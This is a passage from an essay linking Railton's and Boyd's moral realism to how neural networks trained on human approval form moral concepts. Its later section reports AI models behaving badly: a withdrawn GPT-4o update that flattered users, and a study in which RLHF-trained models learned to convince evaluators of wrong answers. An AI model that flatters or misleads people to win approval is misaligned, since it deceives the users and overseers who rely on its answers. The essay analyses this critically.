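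Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, held that a realist about value needs facts that exist whatever we think of them and that affect us enough to shape our thinking. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. Railton thought that what is good for Lonnie is roughly what he would want himself to seek if he had full information about himself and his situation, which here is clear fluids.

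Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he still doesn't know why they help. Railton describes this as trial and error with "selective retention" of wants. This is a selectionist explanation, but Lonnie's wants were selected by his real need for water. They have come to track his good, even though he never perceived it as his good.

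Railton extended the idea to morality, which he understood as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. A society that ignores a group's interests risks unrest, even if all its members believe it is just, and the unrest puts pressure on its norms. He cited rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote as examples. He didn't think progress was guaranteed, and pointed out that plantation slavery began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't rebel, so this pressure protects them only if others take up their interests.

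A critic can say that ignored interests explain the unrest and that the word "unjust" is superfluous. Railton answers that a property can still explain things after it has been reduced to something else. Chemists still explain reactions by valence, although physicists can account for valence in terms of atoms. Railton's answer works if injustice is the neglect of people's interests, but we can't establish that from the history of rebellions.

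Richard Boyd was a realist about morality as well as science. He thought goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, and that the word "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster regulates how we use the word over time. If he is right, a network that learned the word from our text could track the same cluster, much as it can learn about rivers from the writing of people who have seen them.

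Naturalists can therefore accept that training selects for agreement with people and still hold that the resulting concept tracks something real. Street replies that this moves the problem to deciding which natural facts are the moral ones, which people will do using judgements that evolution influenced. (She doesn't count Railton's account of a person's good as realist, because a change in what Lonnie would want on full information could change what is good for him.) Researchers who examine a network would face the same difficulty. They might establish that its concept of wrongness responds to harm without consent, but they could not determine by experimenting on the network whether wrongness is harm without consent.

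Ordinary training also lacks the feedback that corrects people's wants in Railton's account. Lonnie's wants improved because the milk made him ill. A network that recommends milk gets no such correction unless somebody reports what happened afterwards. If Lonnie rates the advice while he is still craving milk, he will probably approve of it.

### Selection for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI wanted helpful answers, but the new signal measured whether users liked them.

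Approval can also diverge from accuracy when people are trying to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback, then gave people limited time to check the models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programming problems.

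This is worse than the bias about foreigners, where the raters judged a fixed set of cases, because a model that learns from approval also changes which answers people see. Suppose that raters approve of 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and 95% of wrong answers that sound confident and cite invented evidence. If only one answer in 1,000 is of this last kind, approval is an excellent sign that an answer is right. But training for approval makes such answers more common, because they score highest. Approval then becomes a much weaker sign that an answer is right, even though the raters are as careful as before.

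Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they knew the right answers. There is no agreed list of right answers to moral questions, so a model that had become better at making bad moral arguments convincing might look like one that had become wiser. Developers could ask raters to reconsider their choices a week later, with more information and after hearing the other side, and count how often they changed their minds. This would bring the ratings closer to what Railton's well-informed people would want and would probably expose much of the flattery, but it would miss the bias about foreigners if the raters still held it on reflection.
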